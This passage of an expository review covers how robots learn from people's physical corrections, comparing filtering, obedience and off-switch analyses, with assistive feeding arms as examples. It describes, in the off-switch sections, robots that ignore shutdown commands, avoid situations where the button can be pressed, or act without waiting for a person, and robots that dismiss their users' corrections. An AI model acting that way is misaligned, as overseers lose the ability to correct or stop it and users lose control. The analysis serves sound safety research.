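As expected, the filter's advantage depended on the robot lacking the feature. The interaction between the learning rule and whether the robot had the feature was significant for both regret (p = 0.0101) and the distance the weights travelled (p < 0.0001).

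In those tasks, the filter only kept things from getting worse. As Bobu and colleagues make clear, a robot with no feature for the cup's angle cannot learn to keep the cup upright, however it treats the pushes. Without the filter, though, the robot also started changing its height above the table, and people then had to correct that too. The instructions told them to do so, and some of the distance the weights travelled probably reflects their attempts to undo what the robot had wrongly learned. Including that distance seems fair, because a person at home would presumably make the same corrections.

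The results for explained corrections are harder to interpret. Bobu and colleagues predicted that the filter would be "not inferior" when the robot has the right feature, and they take the lack of a significant difference as support. But failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, particularly with 12 people. To show that the filter adds little regret, they would have needed to say in advance how much extra regret was acceptable and then rule out anything larger. The p-value of 0.9991 does suggest that average regret was nearly identical in these tasks. A difference in the weights is more plausible, with a p-value of 0.1584, and a larger study might have found one.

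Participants also rated the robot on seven-point scales. They reported less unintended learning with the filter, on a scale that included statements such as "I had to undo corrections that I gave the robot." The filter made no significant difference to their ratings of how well the robot completed the task (p = 0.348) or understood how they wanted it done (p = 0.46).

Bobu and colleagues made separate predictions for explained and unexplained corrections, but they report only one test for each survey scale, so the ratings cannot confirm either prediction on its own. For unintended learning, they report F(1,7) = 9.15 with p = 0.0046, but that F would give a p-value of about 0.02. The most likely explanation is a misprint in the degrees of freedom, and the result is significant at the usual 5% level either way.

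### A comparison by another group

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) used the filter as a baseline for their own learning method, *StROL*. Bajcsy and Losey, who had worked on the earlier methods, were among them. StROL starts from the unfiltered rule and adds an adjustment computed by a neural network. They train the network beforehand on simulated people who push imprecisely, so that a wider range of pushes moves the weights towards the right values.

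Twelve people from Virginia Tech taught a Franka arm to carry a cup across a table with a plate and a pitcher of water on it. They did three tasks each with StROL, the filter, and the one-at-a-time rule. With StROL, they spent significantly less time correcting the arm, and its regret was significantly lower than with either of the other two methods. With those methods, some people corrected the arm for a long time and its regret was still high, while others gave up after a few corrections.

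This comparison favoured StROL in some ways. Its training had included the desired behaviour for two of the three tasks, so it started with a good estimate of what people might want. The robot also had a weight for everything participants were trying to teach, and a filter for unexplained corrections is of little use when every correction can be explained. No robot in the study used the plain unfiltered rule, so the study cannot show whether the filter did better or worse than learning from everything.

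Mehta and colleagues point out that the filter learns only from pushes that are close to optimal, so it may learn nothing from people whose pushes are very noisy. That is a particular worry for assistive robots. Someone with a tremor or a weak grip may never push efficiently, and the robot could then ignore many of her corrections even when it has exactly the right feature. She may also have to keep using the robot, unlike the laboratory participants who gave up after a few minutes on one that learned too little.

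### From learning less to not learning

Bobu and colleagues propose an assistive robot that would "simply dismiss" a correction it cannot explain, but neither experiment tested such a robot. The robot in the user study learned less from a push the more confident it was that the push was unexplained, and it learned nothing only if it was certain.

The difference between grading pushes and discarding them matters most when a person persists. Suppose the woman keeps repeating the same push and w stays at 0.1. Each push raises the table weight by 0.03, so it reaches 0.5 after ten pushes, the value the unfiltered rule would reach after one. If the robot discarded the pushes outright, the weight would stay at 0.2. Discarding is better in her case because she never cared about the table. But if she had been pushing clumsily at something the robot could represent, the graded filter would eventually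 have given her what she wanted, while a robot that discards would have ignored all ten pushes. The user study measured neither the added protection from discarding when the robot is right about a push nor the added harm when it is wrong.

The user study also doesn't establish who the filter would work for. Its participants were young, mostly technical, and told what to want. They had no stake in how the cup was carried, and they knew the experiment would soon be over. An older person who depends on the arm every day might push it differently, and might react differently if it kept ignoring her corrections. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple motion tasks with a few features and do not know how the method degrades beyond that.

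*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people, ten times as many people as in either experiment on the filter. Wang cites the 2020 method as a way to tell when a robot's model cannot explain a correction, but studies how much a robot can learn from when people choose to intervene. The filter uses only the push itself, not its timing, so a woman who waits until the arm is about to touch her and one who idly adjusts it from a distance would get the same β̂ for the same push and the same change in features.

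No one in the user study pushed the robot away from their body, although Bobu and colleagues introduce the problem with that example. People made such pushes only in the single-push experiment, where the robot was not learning. The unexplained corrections that the filter handled well were about a cup carried too high or at the wrong angle, and ignoring those risks little more than spilled coffee.

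## Over-trust and under-trust in human input

A man with a spinal cord injury eats lunch with the help of a robot arm. He can't grip a fork, but he can nudge the arm with his forearm when it does something he dislikes. The robot has features for the fork's speed and its height above the table, but none for the side from which the fork reaches his mouth.

Suppose a robot arm is feeding a man, and he knocks it downwards with his elbow as he turns to talk to his sister. If the robot treats the knock as a request for a lower path, it over-trusts its input, because it learns from a correction he didn't intend. Later he pushes the fork sideways on purpose because it comes up in front of his face and blocks his view of her. The robot under-trusts its input if it dismisses that push.

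Over-trust and under-trust here describe errors that the robot makes about a person. Research on human-robot interaction mostly uses the terms for errors that a person makes about a robot. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), for example, defines under-trust as a state in which a robot can do more than its user trusts it to do, which causes the user needless stress and work. A robot's errors about human input can also affect its user's trust in it. A robot that learns from every bump may well lose its user's confidence for good reason.

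Which error the robot makes depends on what the push was and what the robot does with it:

| The push | The robot learns from it | The robot discards it |
|---|---|---|
| accidental | over-trust | no error |
| meant, and the robot has the feature | no error | under-trust |
| meant, but the robot lacks the feature | over-trust | under-trust |

A robot that lacks the feature a person is correcting for will err whether it learns from the correction or discards it. The filter that Bobu and colleagues propose replaces over-trust with under-trust in such a robot, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much each error harms the person.

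### What each error costs at the table

Suppose the knock lowers the fork's total height by 3. Under the unfiltered rule, with α at 0.1, the weight on height rises by 0.3. From then on, at this meal and later ones, the fork travels low across his lap and climbs steeply to his mouth. He notices the new path at once but has no particular reason to connect it with his elbow.

A filter might not have helped. A knock straight down lowers the fork efficiently, so β̂ is high and the robot learns from the knock.

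To get the old path back, he has to push the fork up. With the unfiltered robot, one push that raises the total by 3 restores the weight. A robot with a filter applies the same test to his deliberate push as it did to the accident, so it can over-trust the accident and then under-trust the repair. If he can only reach the arm at an awkward angle, and the robot scales the update by w = 0.2 as a result, each push takes back 0.06 and he needs five of them to undo one knock.

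When the robot wrongly dismisses a push, its weights don't change, so there is nothing to undo. If the robot has the right feature, a better-aimed push can still teach it. But the arm returns to its path whenever the man it is feeding lets go, so at every mouthful he has to push again or eat with a fork in his line of sight.

A person whose corrections are ignored knows it, but the robot's designer may not. The robot's log would show steady weights and no sudden changes, just as it would if the robot were working well. In the filter's user study, a robot that ignored everyone would get a perfect score on one of the two measures, the distance the weights travelled. Regret, the other measure, would reveal the problem, but only because the experimenters knew the right path.

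Over-trust and under-trust also affect different people. If the arm learns a wrong habit, that affects anyone it serves next, and a caregiver may have to correct it. The person who made the correction is the one affected when the arm dismisses it, and this is most often someone whose weak grip or tremor makes a deliberate push look inefficient.

### How good real corrections are

The case for filtering is stronger if people's corrections are often poor. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Q-OIL* for robots that learn a task while a person supervises. Eight people experienced in operating robots remotely watched a simulated arm learn three manipulation tasks and took over with a hand controller when it seemed to be failing or making no progress. People controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps recorded across 24 training runs.

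The researchers graded the corrections by training an expert policy for each task and using it to estimate how many steps remained to the goal. They divided the number of steps needed after a given action by the number needed after the best action, so the best action scores 1 and worse actions score higher. Human interventions averaged 3.16, full human demonstrations averaged 1.91, and the expert scored 1.00 by construction. In 83.0% of the stretches under human control, the arm progressed more slowly than it would have under the expert, and in 30.1% it ended up further from the goal. The person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so at the low end, choosing the human's action over the robot's was barely better than choosing at random.

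The robot's individual actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but by then its progress had stalled or reversed over several steps. A robot that looks for the fault in its motion at the moment of contact may therefore not find it.

These figures are a good reason not to copy corrections blindly, but they measure only progress towards finishing a task, not whether the person liked how the robot did it. After training, the robot's policy often preferred different actions from the ones people had taken in the same situations, and by the expert's estimates its own were at least as good. Since both usually succeeded, Teegavarapu and colleagues think the better explanation is that people and robot had found different valid solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. That difference is a nuisance to someone training a robot to pick up a can,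 but it may be the whole point of a correction from the man at lunch. A robot that treated a push as mistaken because it slowed progress to the goal would under-trust the pushes that express a preference.

Teegavarapu and colleagues have the robot explore what people do when they correct it, instead of discarding the corrections or treating them as instructions. Their method encourages this by adding a small bonus to the robot's reward whenever a person is in control. As people step in less, the bonus matters less, and the robot keeps the behavior that earns the reward for finishing the task. When four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, this method did best, ahead of one that imitated the corrections directly.

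The bonus for being corrected can also reward the behaviour that made the person step in, because reinforcement learning passes value backwards from each situation to the ones that led to it. This kind of over-trust would teach a robot to behave in ways that need correcting. The researchers prevent this by keeping a separate estimate of value that leaves the bonus out. When they removed the separation in simulation, success fell as the bonus grew.

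The method is hard to apply to an assistive arm because it relies on the task reward to eventually outweigh bad advice. The arm has no comparable measure of whether the man liked how it brought him his fork, so his corrections are most of the evidence it has.

Accidental input also turns up in tests with disabled users. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), a robot fed yogurt to eight people with motor impairments and succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts. The one failure happened when a participant pressed the stop button by accident. The robot was right to stop, and the participant missed one spoonful. The response would have been over-trust only if the robot had also learned something from the press, such as a preference for smaller portions. One accidental press in a hundred attempts is a poor guide to how often people bump into a robot's arm,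 because pressing a button takes a more specific movement.

### How much control disabled users want

Ignoring a correction does more harm if the person wanted some control. Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010), in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, followed ten people with spinal cord injuries who used an assistive arm in weekly sessions for three weeks. One randomly chosen group steered the gripper themselves, while the other clicked on an object on a screen and the arm fetched it. The automatic arm needed fewer commands, but average satisfaction was slightly higher with manual control, at 2.19 against 2.00 on a scale from −3 to +3.

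A gap that small among ten people is weak evidence. Within the group using the automatic arm, people who had to give it more commands were much less satisfied (r = −0.90). Among those who steered for themselves, the link was weak and not significant (r = −0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that people tolerate their own poor performance better than the robot's. If the same holds for a robot that learns, someone who has to repeat a push because the robot dismissed it will probably blame the robot for the repetition. With so few participants, though, one or two people could produce a correlation like this.

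*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) is a journal account of what appears to be the same trial. By the end, the manual users had improved enough to finish about as quickly as the others. They still worked significantly harder, but the easier mode did not bring a matching gain in satisfaction.

People with more severe impairments may see it differently. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had a robot feed fruit to ten people with mobility impairments. In one version, the person chose how the robot should skewer the fruit, how it should bring it to the mouth, and when. Other versions automated one of these choices, sometimes with deliberate errors. Neither this group nor eight more people who watched videos online showed a significant preference between the levels of autonomy. But participants with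 greater limitations gave significantly higher scores on the questions about autonomy (p < 0.03). One of them wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except the speed.

A person can be glad to hand over nearly every decision to a robot and still care a great deal about one of them, so a general liking for robot autonomy does not justify dismissing that person's corrections.

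On average, participants said they would accept errors in about 30% of attempts to pick up food and 25% of attempts to bring it to the mouth. The robot in the study recovered from each error after one try, so a designer can't infer from those answers how people would feel about an error that comes back at every meal.

The same study gives an idea of how demanding input can be. One participant, who had used an arm with no autonomy, estimated that steering it to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth would take him about 45 minutes. The study's trials averaged a minute and a half. Several participants worked their devices with a head button or by sipping and puffing on a tube, and two had little or no movement in their necks. These participants could not have corrected the robot by pushing it. The filter measures effort by adding up torques at the arm's joints, and that measure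 has no direct counterpart for a puff of air.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) cites earlier work in which people preferred more help on difficult tasks, even though it left them less control. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, adjusted how they split control with a robotic arm, and all of them settled on an arrangement.

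In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 21 people, aged 18 to 34 and recruited at a university, about imaginary household robots. Participants wanted more control when a task was risky, such as making a snack for a child with allergies. They also rated how far they would feel in charge of each robot on a five-point scale. In the researchers' model, compared with a robot the user steered, ratings were 0.87 points lower for a robot that acted autonomously on what its user had taught it and 1.88 points lower for one that acted autonomously on its manufacturer's program.

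So autonomy seems to have bothered these respondents less than having somebody else decide what the robot does. They were told that the robot they could teach would follow their preferences and that they could take over. A robot that ignores some of its owner's lessons without notice only partly fits that description, and its owner may come to feel about it more as respondents felt about the manufacturer's robot. The survey did not cover this, and its respondents had little experience using robots.

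None of these studies tested a correction filter, and no study with disabled participants appears to have done so. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), for example, included four care-home residents with limited mobility, but it compared two kinds of spoon.

### When the robot does not follow

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to showing how people react to a robot that sets their input aside. The researchers asked 51 people to clear two bottles off a table by steering a robot arm with a joystick. Each person first said which bottle they wanted to take first, and the researchers made the other one the better choice by the robot's measure. Everyone did the task three times with one of three robots. One ignored the joystick and always went for the better bottle, another helped the person reach whichever bottle they seemed to want, and a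 third, the "mutual adaptation" robot, tried to find out whether the person would change their mind.

The mutual-adaptation robot kept probabilities for which bottle the person was aiming at and for how adaptable they were, meaning how likely they were to switch to the robot's goal after seeing it move that way. Its reward was 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the other, minus a penalty for each step on which its action disagreed with the person's. If someone kept steering left while the arm moved right, the robot lowered its estimate of their adaptability. The expected penalty for further disagreement then outweighed the extra reward for the better bottle, so the robot followed their steering.

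The robot that ignored everyone got the best task score because it always took the bottle the researchers had designated. People trusted it less than they trusted the mutual-adaptation robot (p = 0.010) and rated their collaboration with it lower (p = 0.017). Neither rating differed significantly between the mutual-adaptation robot and the one that followed people. Occasional resistance may therefore reduce trust only a little if people can change the robot's behavior by persisting. A strict correction filter resembles the robot that ignored people because it treats the tenth identical push the same as the first.

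Some of the lost trust may have come from surprise, which complicates the comparison. By the paper's account, the researchers warned people in the two adapting groups that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow them, but gave no such warning to the group whose robot never followed them. It would be easy to warn the owner of a filtering robot, though nobody seems to have tested whether a warning helps. The robot in the study also ignored people because one bottle was better, whereas a filter dismisses a push because the robot can't explain it. That is a much weaker reason to overrule someone about a personal choice such as lunch.

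A robot can also overrule people without ignoring them. This can happen in shared autonomy, where the robot blends their commands with its own guess at their goal. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) reports an 18-person study in which standard methods got in users' way and caused a lot of frustration when the robot's list of possible goals was wrong or incomplete. The researchers limit the robot's share of control to 80% so that people always keep some influence over the arm.

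A robot may regain people's trust by responding to their corrections. In *Repairing Human Trust by Promptly Correcting Robot Mistakes* (2021), 252 people watched videos of a robot making mistakes and told it in words what was wrong. Their ratings moved from distrust to trust after the robot corrected itself. The size of the recovery is hard to judge because the researchers had suggested that participants choose one of the two "distrust" ratings for the faulty performance.

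Trust can also return when the robot has not improved. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) had robots make errors while bathing and feeding people. During bathing, younger adults' trust dropped when the errors began, then returned to its starting level while the errors continued. A designer who surveyed them only at the end would have missed the drop. The pattern depended on the task and on people's age.

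### When people stop correcting

People sometimes change what they do instead of how they feel. In their last trial, nine of the 16 people who worked with the mutual-adaptation robot steered towards the bottle they had not originally wanted, and 12 did so at least once. Only two of the 17 people who worked with the robot that followed them ever switched. When Nikolaidis and colleagues asked those who switched why, only one gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour.

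The researchers hoped for this result because the other bottle was better by their measure. But a robot trying to learn those nine people's preferences from their final trial would have wrongly concluded that they had agreed with it all along. Some may have been persuaded and others may have decided that a bottle wasn't worth an argument, but the joystick data look the same in both cases.

If the feeding arm dismisses the sideways push often enough, the man may give up, as some participants in the comparison with StROL did, and lean around the fork to see his sister. Over-trust can also discourage corrections, because someone who finds that every nudge also changes the fork's height has good reason to stop nudging. Under the learning rules described so far, the weights do not change without a push, so once the person stops correcting it, the robot keeps its current behavior.

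Researchers often treat fewer corrections as a sign of success. Teegavarapu and colleagues counted interventions as human effort, and Bajcsy and colleagues measured force and time in contact with the arm. Both also checked whether the robot was doing better, which rules out that people had just given up. In someone's home there is no agreed correct path to check against, so a week without corrections could mean that the arm has learned how the person likes to eat or that the person has stopped trying to correct it.

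## Why the same signal can be a reason to obey

The case for discarding an unexplained correction has four steps:

1. The correction fits none of the preferences the robot can represent.
2. If the robot learned from it anyway, it would change the wrong weights.
3. The weights it already has are better than weights changed by mistake.
4. So the robot should keep its existing plan.

If the robot is right that a correction fits nothing it knows, learning from it would change the wrong weights, because the robot can only change weights it has. When the woman pushed the arm away from her body, the robot changed its table weight. Keeping the old weights is also reasonable. If an accidental movement is equally likely to raise or lower a weight, learning from it increases the weight's average squared error, however bad the old value was.

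The conclusion is the weak point because it is about the plan, while everything before it is about the weights. Bobu and colleagues connect the two through the robot's planning method, which picks the path with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the robot's belief about what the person wants. If β is zero under every hypothesis, the push doesn't change that belief, so the robot picks the same path as if nobody had touched it.

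That calculation is correct, but it compares paths only by the features the robot has. An unexplained push suggests that the person cares about a feature the robot lacks, and cares enough to put a hand on a moving arm. The robot also made its old plan without that feature, so the push gives it a reason to distrust that plan as well as anything it would learn from the push.

### When disobedience helps

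*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) starts from the opposite worry, that a robot might obey too much. A car should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

They study a simple game. In each round, a person orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot either takes it or does something else. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features. The robot and the person both want a high reward, but only the person knows the weights. Each round offers a new set of actions, and the robot's choice in one round doesn't affect the next.

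A blindly obedient robot always does what it is told. The alternative is a robot that estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes whichever action is best by that estimate, whether or not the person ordered it. Milli and colleagues compare the two with a pair of measures. Obedience is the probability that the robot carries out the human's order. The autonomy advantage is how much more reward the robot earns, on average, than it would have earned by following orders:

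autonomy advantage = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

Suppose that in each round one action is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing, and that a person names the best one 80% of the time. A robot that always obeys her averages 0.8. A robot can do better than that only if it sometimes disobeys. One that has learned her preferences picks the best action every time and averages 1, so its autonomy advantage is 0.2. Its obedience is 0.8, because it disobeys exactly when she makes a mistake.

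Milli and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the robot's model is right. A robot that acts on the average of its beliefs about the weights never does worse in expectation, in any round, than a blindly obedient one. The two behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake. The first robot's advantage is eventually larger when a person's orders are often wrong, as when a tremor garbles her commands, but it also takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are poorer evidence.

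Their β is the inverse of the one used so far, because they divide by it where Bobu and colleagues multiply. Zero therefore means a perfectly rational person, and a very large value means one who chooses at random. Most of their simulations use a β of 2, with ten actions and ten features. That is 0.5 on the scale used here, or about 1.5 once the weights are scaled to length one, because the simulated weights have an average length of about 3.1.

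A wrong β does not change which action a robot chooses if it uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the weights that make the orders so far most probable. The error makes all the weights too large or too small by the same factor, but the robot only needs to rank the actions, and the ranking stays the same. This overlap between β and the size of the weights is why Bobu and colleagues fixed that size. A wrong β can change the choice of a robot that averages over its beliefs, because β also determines how far the orders outweigh what the robot believed at the start.

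### A robot with too few features

This assumes that the robot's features cover everything the person cares about. When Milli and colleagues removed features from the simulated robot, it obeyed less often than it would have with the right model, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning it would have done better to follow every order.

A small example from their proofs shows how this happens. There are three actions, each with two features:

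- (−1, −1)
- (0, 0)
- (1, 1)

The best action is (1, 1) if the two weights add up to more than zero and (−1, −1) if they add up to less than zero. If they add up to zero, all three actions tie. No weights make the middle action better than both of the others, so a robot that picks the best action by its own estimate will not follow an order to take the middle one.

Now suppose the actions are three paths for a cup, the features are height and speed, and the middle path also stays farther from the person's body. Let this clearance be a third feature, equal to 1 for the middle path and 0 for the other two. If the person gives height and speed a weight of 0.5 each and clearance a weight of 3, the three paths are worth −1, 3 and 1 to her, so she orders the middle one. A robot without the clearance feature takes one of the others. Even if it picks the better of them, it earns 1 where obedience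 would have earned 3, so its autonomy advantage in that round is −2.

The filter would flag the same order. If the robot considers only weights that are zero or positive, as in the demonstration study, the path that is high and fast is always its best option. The more rational the robot assumes she is, the less likely it thinks she is to choose the middle path, so β = 0 fits best under every hypothesis. Bobu and colleagues would have an assistive robot ignore her here, but by Milli and colleagues' measure it should obey her.

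The geometry also explains why the number of features affects obedience. An ordered action can be optimal only if it lies at an outer corner of the set of options when they are plotted by the robot's features. With one feature and ten random actions, only the highest and the lowest qualify, so the robot would refuse the other eight even as a first order. With nine or more features, each of ten random actions is best under some weights. Extra features therefore make the robot more willing to obey, and in the simulations a robot with irrelevant features still ended up with the full autonomy advantage. Milli and colleagues conclude that a designer should err towards too many features rather than too few. That is sound advice for a simulated game, but in practice someone has to think of the features, and the woman with the cup has her problem because nobody thought of the one she needed.

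### Ten orders on probation

Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to detect that it lacks a feature. The robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it calculates the maximum-likelihood weights from that order alone and checks whether it would choose the ordered action under those weights. A maximum-likelihood robot follows a first order whenever any weights make the action optimal (provided the weights are allowed to be large enough), so with a good model it should agree nearly every time. If it agrees less often than some threshold just below 100%, it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate.

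In simulation, the robot with this check performed better than the one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The check tests almost the same thing as situational confidence, which is whether anything the robot can represent would explain what the person did. When nothing would, the robot with the check obeys her from then on, while the robot using situational confidence dismisses her.

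The evidence for the check is weaker than the evidence for the filter, since no people took part. The simulated person chose orders by the noisily rational model, so her errors were mostly small and her orders were always related to what she wanted. The game did not include accidental input, such as a man knocking the arm with his elbow. The check can also miss a missing feature. By the same geometry as above, a robot with nine of the ten relevant features could find weights to justify any single order among ten random actions, and would pass. The robot also stops checking after the tenth order, so the check would not detect that the person had later started to care about something new.

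The two settings also differ in what the robot receives. An order names an action the robot can carry out, whereas a push is a force at one moment, so the robot has to decide what obeying it would mean for the rest of the path.

### Yielding, changing the path and changing the weights

A robot can respond to a push in three separate ways. It can yield to the hand while the hand is there. It can change its path for the rest of the task. And it can change its learned preferences, which will affect later tasks as well. The methods described so far combine these differently:

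| | Yields to the push | Changes the rest of the path | Changes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered rule | yes | yes, by replanning with new weights | yes |
| Discarding | yes | no | no |
| Obeying without learning | yes | yes, by keeping the bent path | no |

Much of the disagreement goes away once these are separate. Nobody proposes that the arm should resist the woman's hand, and impedance control already lets it give way. Nor does obedience require learning. Milli and colleagues' blindly obedient robot doesn't use weights, and it would leave the woman's table weight at 0.2, as the filter aims to. Both analyses treat what the robot would infer from an order or a push it can't explain as unreliable, but one has the robot return to its old plan and the other has it follow the person's command.

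In Bobu and colleagues' system, the path depends entirely on the weights, so the plan stays the same unless the weights change. The argument for discarding corrections therefore leaves out the option of following a correction without learning from it. The robot has already computed the bent path, which it compares with the old one, and it could follow that path to the end of the task. The bending formula uses no features or weights, so a missing feature can't distort it.

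After the woman lets go, the arm would stay further from her body for that stretch of the trip. On the next trip it would come close again and she would have to push it again, a drawback that Losey and colleagues found with a robot that only bends its path. Pushing again is a nuisance, but a smaller one than having to hold the arm away for as long as it is near her.

When the push was an accident, keeping the bent path is the worse choice, though not by much. If the man at lunch knocks the arm with his elbow, the fork takes an odd route for one mouthful and, under the unfiltered rule, at later meals too. If, to use invented numbers, an odd route does him 1 unit of harm and ignoring a push he meant does 4, because the fork stays in front of his face, then the robot should keep the bent path whenever the chance that he meant the push is above 20%. A low β̂ isn't enough to determine that chance,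 because a stray bump and a deliberate push about a missing feature can waste the same amount of effort.

Keeping the bent path has problems too. The formula doesn't account for whether the new path runs into the laptop, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the person's action is often no better than the robot's, at least for finishing the task.

### Why a robot would let itself be stopped

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is also about whether a robot should follow a person's command or its own plan. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much it is worth to the person, who does know. The robot can take the action in a way she can't prevent, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

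Say the action has an 80% chance of being worth 2 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −5. Going ahead is worth 0.6 on average. If the robot waits and she always decides correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, and the average rises to 1.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse when the person is rational, and is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

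Human mistakes reduce the benefit of waiting. If she decides wrongly with probability e in either direction, waiting is worth 1.6 − 2.6e, so it beats going ahead only if she errs less than about 38% of the time. If the robot is instead 98% sure that the action is good, waiting is better only if she errs less than about 5% of the time. The threshold falls because the robot is more confident, even if her judgement is as good as before.

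When the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the trade-off has a compact form:

incentive to wait = σ² × S − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot)

S measures how much more likely she is, on average, to allow the action as its value to her rises. The part after the minus sign is what the robot would lose if a random event, such as a lightning strike, triggered its off switch. If her decisions don't depend on the action's value, S is zero and the robot has no reason to wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other beliefs and other kinds of human error.

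A robot that discards pushes it can't explain treats them much like lightning, as events unrelated to what the person wants. A β of zero represents this assumption, and under it the robot is right to carry on. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the general case, in which an agent regards its goal as settled and human intervention as outside interference that can teach it nothing. But the woman's push depended strongly on how good the path was for her, and it looked random only in terms of the features the robot had. Whether the robot should discard or obey a push it can't explain depends largely on whether it should assume that the person is acting at random or that its own model has a gap.

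Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think some people's commands deserve little weight. They argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They add that this argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it rests on the toddler's limited ability to reason. The filter can't make this distinction, because it gives a child's well-aimed push a higher β̂ than a shaky push from an adult who knows what she wants.

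Making the robot as unsure as possible can't be the remedy, because in their simulations a robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence. More uncertainty made it ineffective. The loss grew with the number of actions available, and an arm planning a path has many.

Having no uncertainty is also a problem, and the robots that learn from pushes come close to this because they keep a single best guess at the weights. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a robot that estimates a person's preferences with a machine-learning model. It proves that if the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if the model includes uncertainty. The filter's estimate of β might supply some of that uncertainty. A low β could count as evidence that the plan may be wrong, as well as shrinking the update, and the robot would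 then have more reason to follow the push.

### When the uncertainty is about the wrong things

Uncertainty helps only if it covers the actual mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the problem of wrong models to future work, and Carey (2017) took it up in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the family of models in which a robot and a person share a goal that only the person knows. Carey adapts Milli and colleagues' game so that the robot's reward formula may contain an error.

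In his main example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot's formula is 2 + 52θ. This robot rates the risky action above the safe one whatever θ is. It is properly uncertain about θ and can learn θ perfectly from the person's orders, but neither changes its choice. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, it takes the risky action against orders. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is about −1.

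Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to earn 54 by ignoring it. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the command, the person can order the safe action first and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which earns 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot avoids situations in which the person can press the shutdown button whenever it can. Carey also tries rewarding the robot for shutting down, but too large a reward makes even a working robot shut down. If the reward only makes up for what the robot would lose, even a trivial gain from avoiding the button brings the problem back.

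A missing feature can have the same effect as the wrong sign here. A robot with no feature for the woman's body can be very unsure about all the weights it has and still have no reason to think she knows better.

Carey also objects to the ten-order check. Suppose a person always chooses the better of two actions, but the robot can't tell them apart and records them as the same action. Its model predicts every order perfectly, so the robot passes the check, begins to act for itself, and performs the worse action every time. Something similar could happen with the cup if her push moved the arm away from her body but left height, speed and laptop distance unchanged. The two paths would have identical feature totals, so the robot would not register that she had asked for a change.

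His own suggestion is a small, simple module that detects shutdown commands and overrides everything else, with code short enough to verify. Some part of the robot has to work, and it is better for safety to depend on one small part than on every feature, prior and formula being right. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt proved that a preference-inferring agent shuts down when it should under certain conditions, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed. An arm that doesn't measure where her body is will have trouble meeting the second condition.

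An assistive arm under impedance control already partly follows Carey's recommendation, since it yields when a person pushes it, whatever its weights are. A rule to keep the bent path would extend this compliance to the rest of the task. The arm also has little incentive to stay out of people's reach, because Bobu and colleagues' planner typically assumes that nobody will push it in future. A planner that predicted and penalized pushes could have that incentive, so Carey's worry about robots that avoid the button may become more relevant as these arms improve.

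### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

The original off-switch game favours the person because she knows everything the robot knows, plus her own preferences. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They find that even when the person is perfectly rational, the robot's best policy is sometimes to act without waiting for her.

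In their main example, an assistant has some code that will delete files on a person's computer. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. Each combination is equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

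If the assistant always waits for her, she learns nothing from its waiting. Her best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. She keeps the same policy, and the average rises to 1.75. Running legacy code risks at most 1, so the assistant can save her veto for the code that could crash her computer.

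Garber and colleagues show that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make all the decisions without loss. When each side knows something the other doesn't, the effects of extra information are hard to predict. In a variant with three operating-system versions, telling the person exactly which version she has makes the best assistant defer to her less often. Garber and colleagues assume that there is only one decision, that consulting the person carries no penalty, and that she makes no mistakes. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

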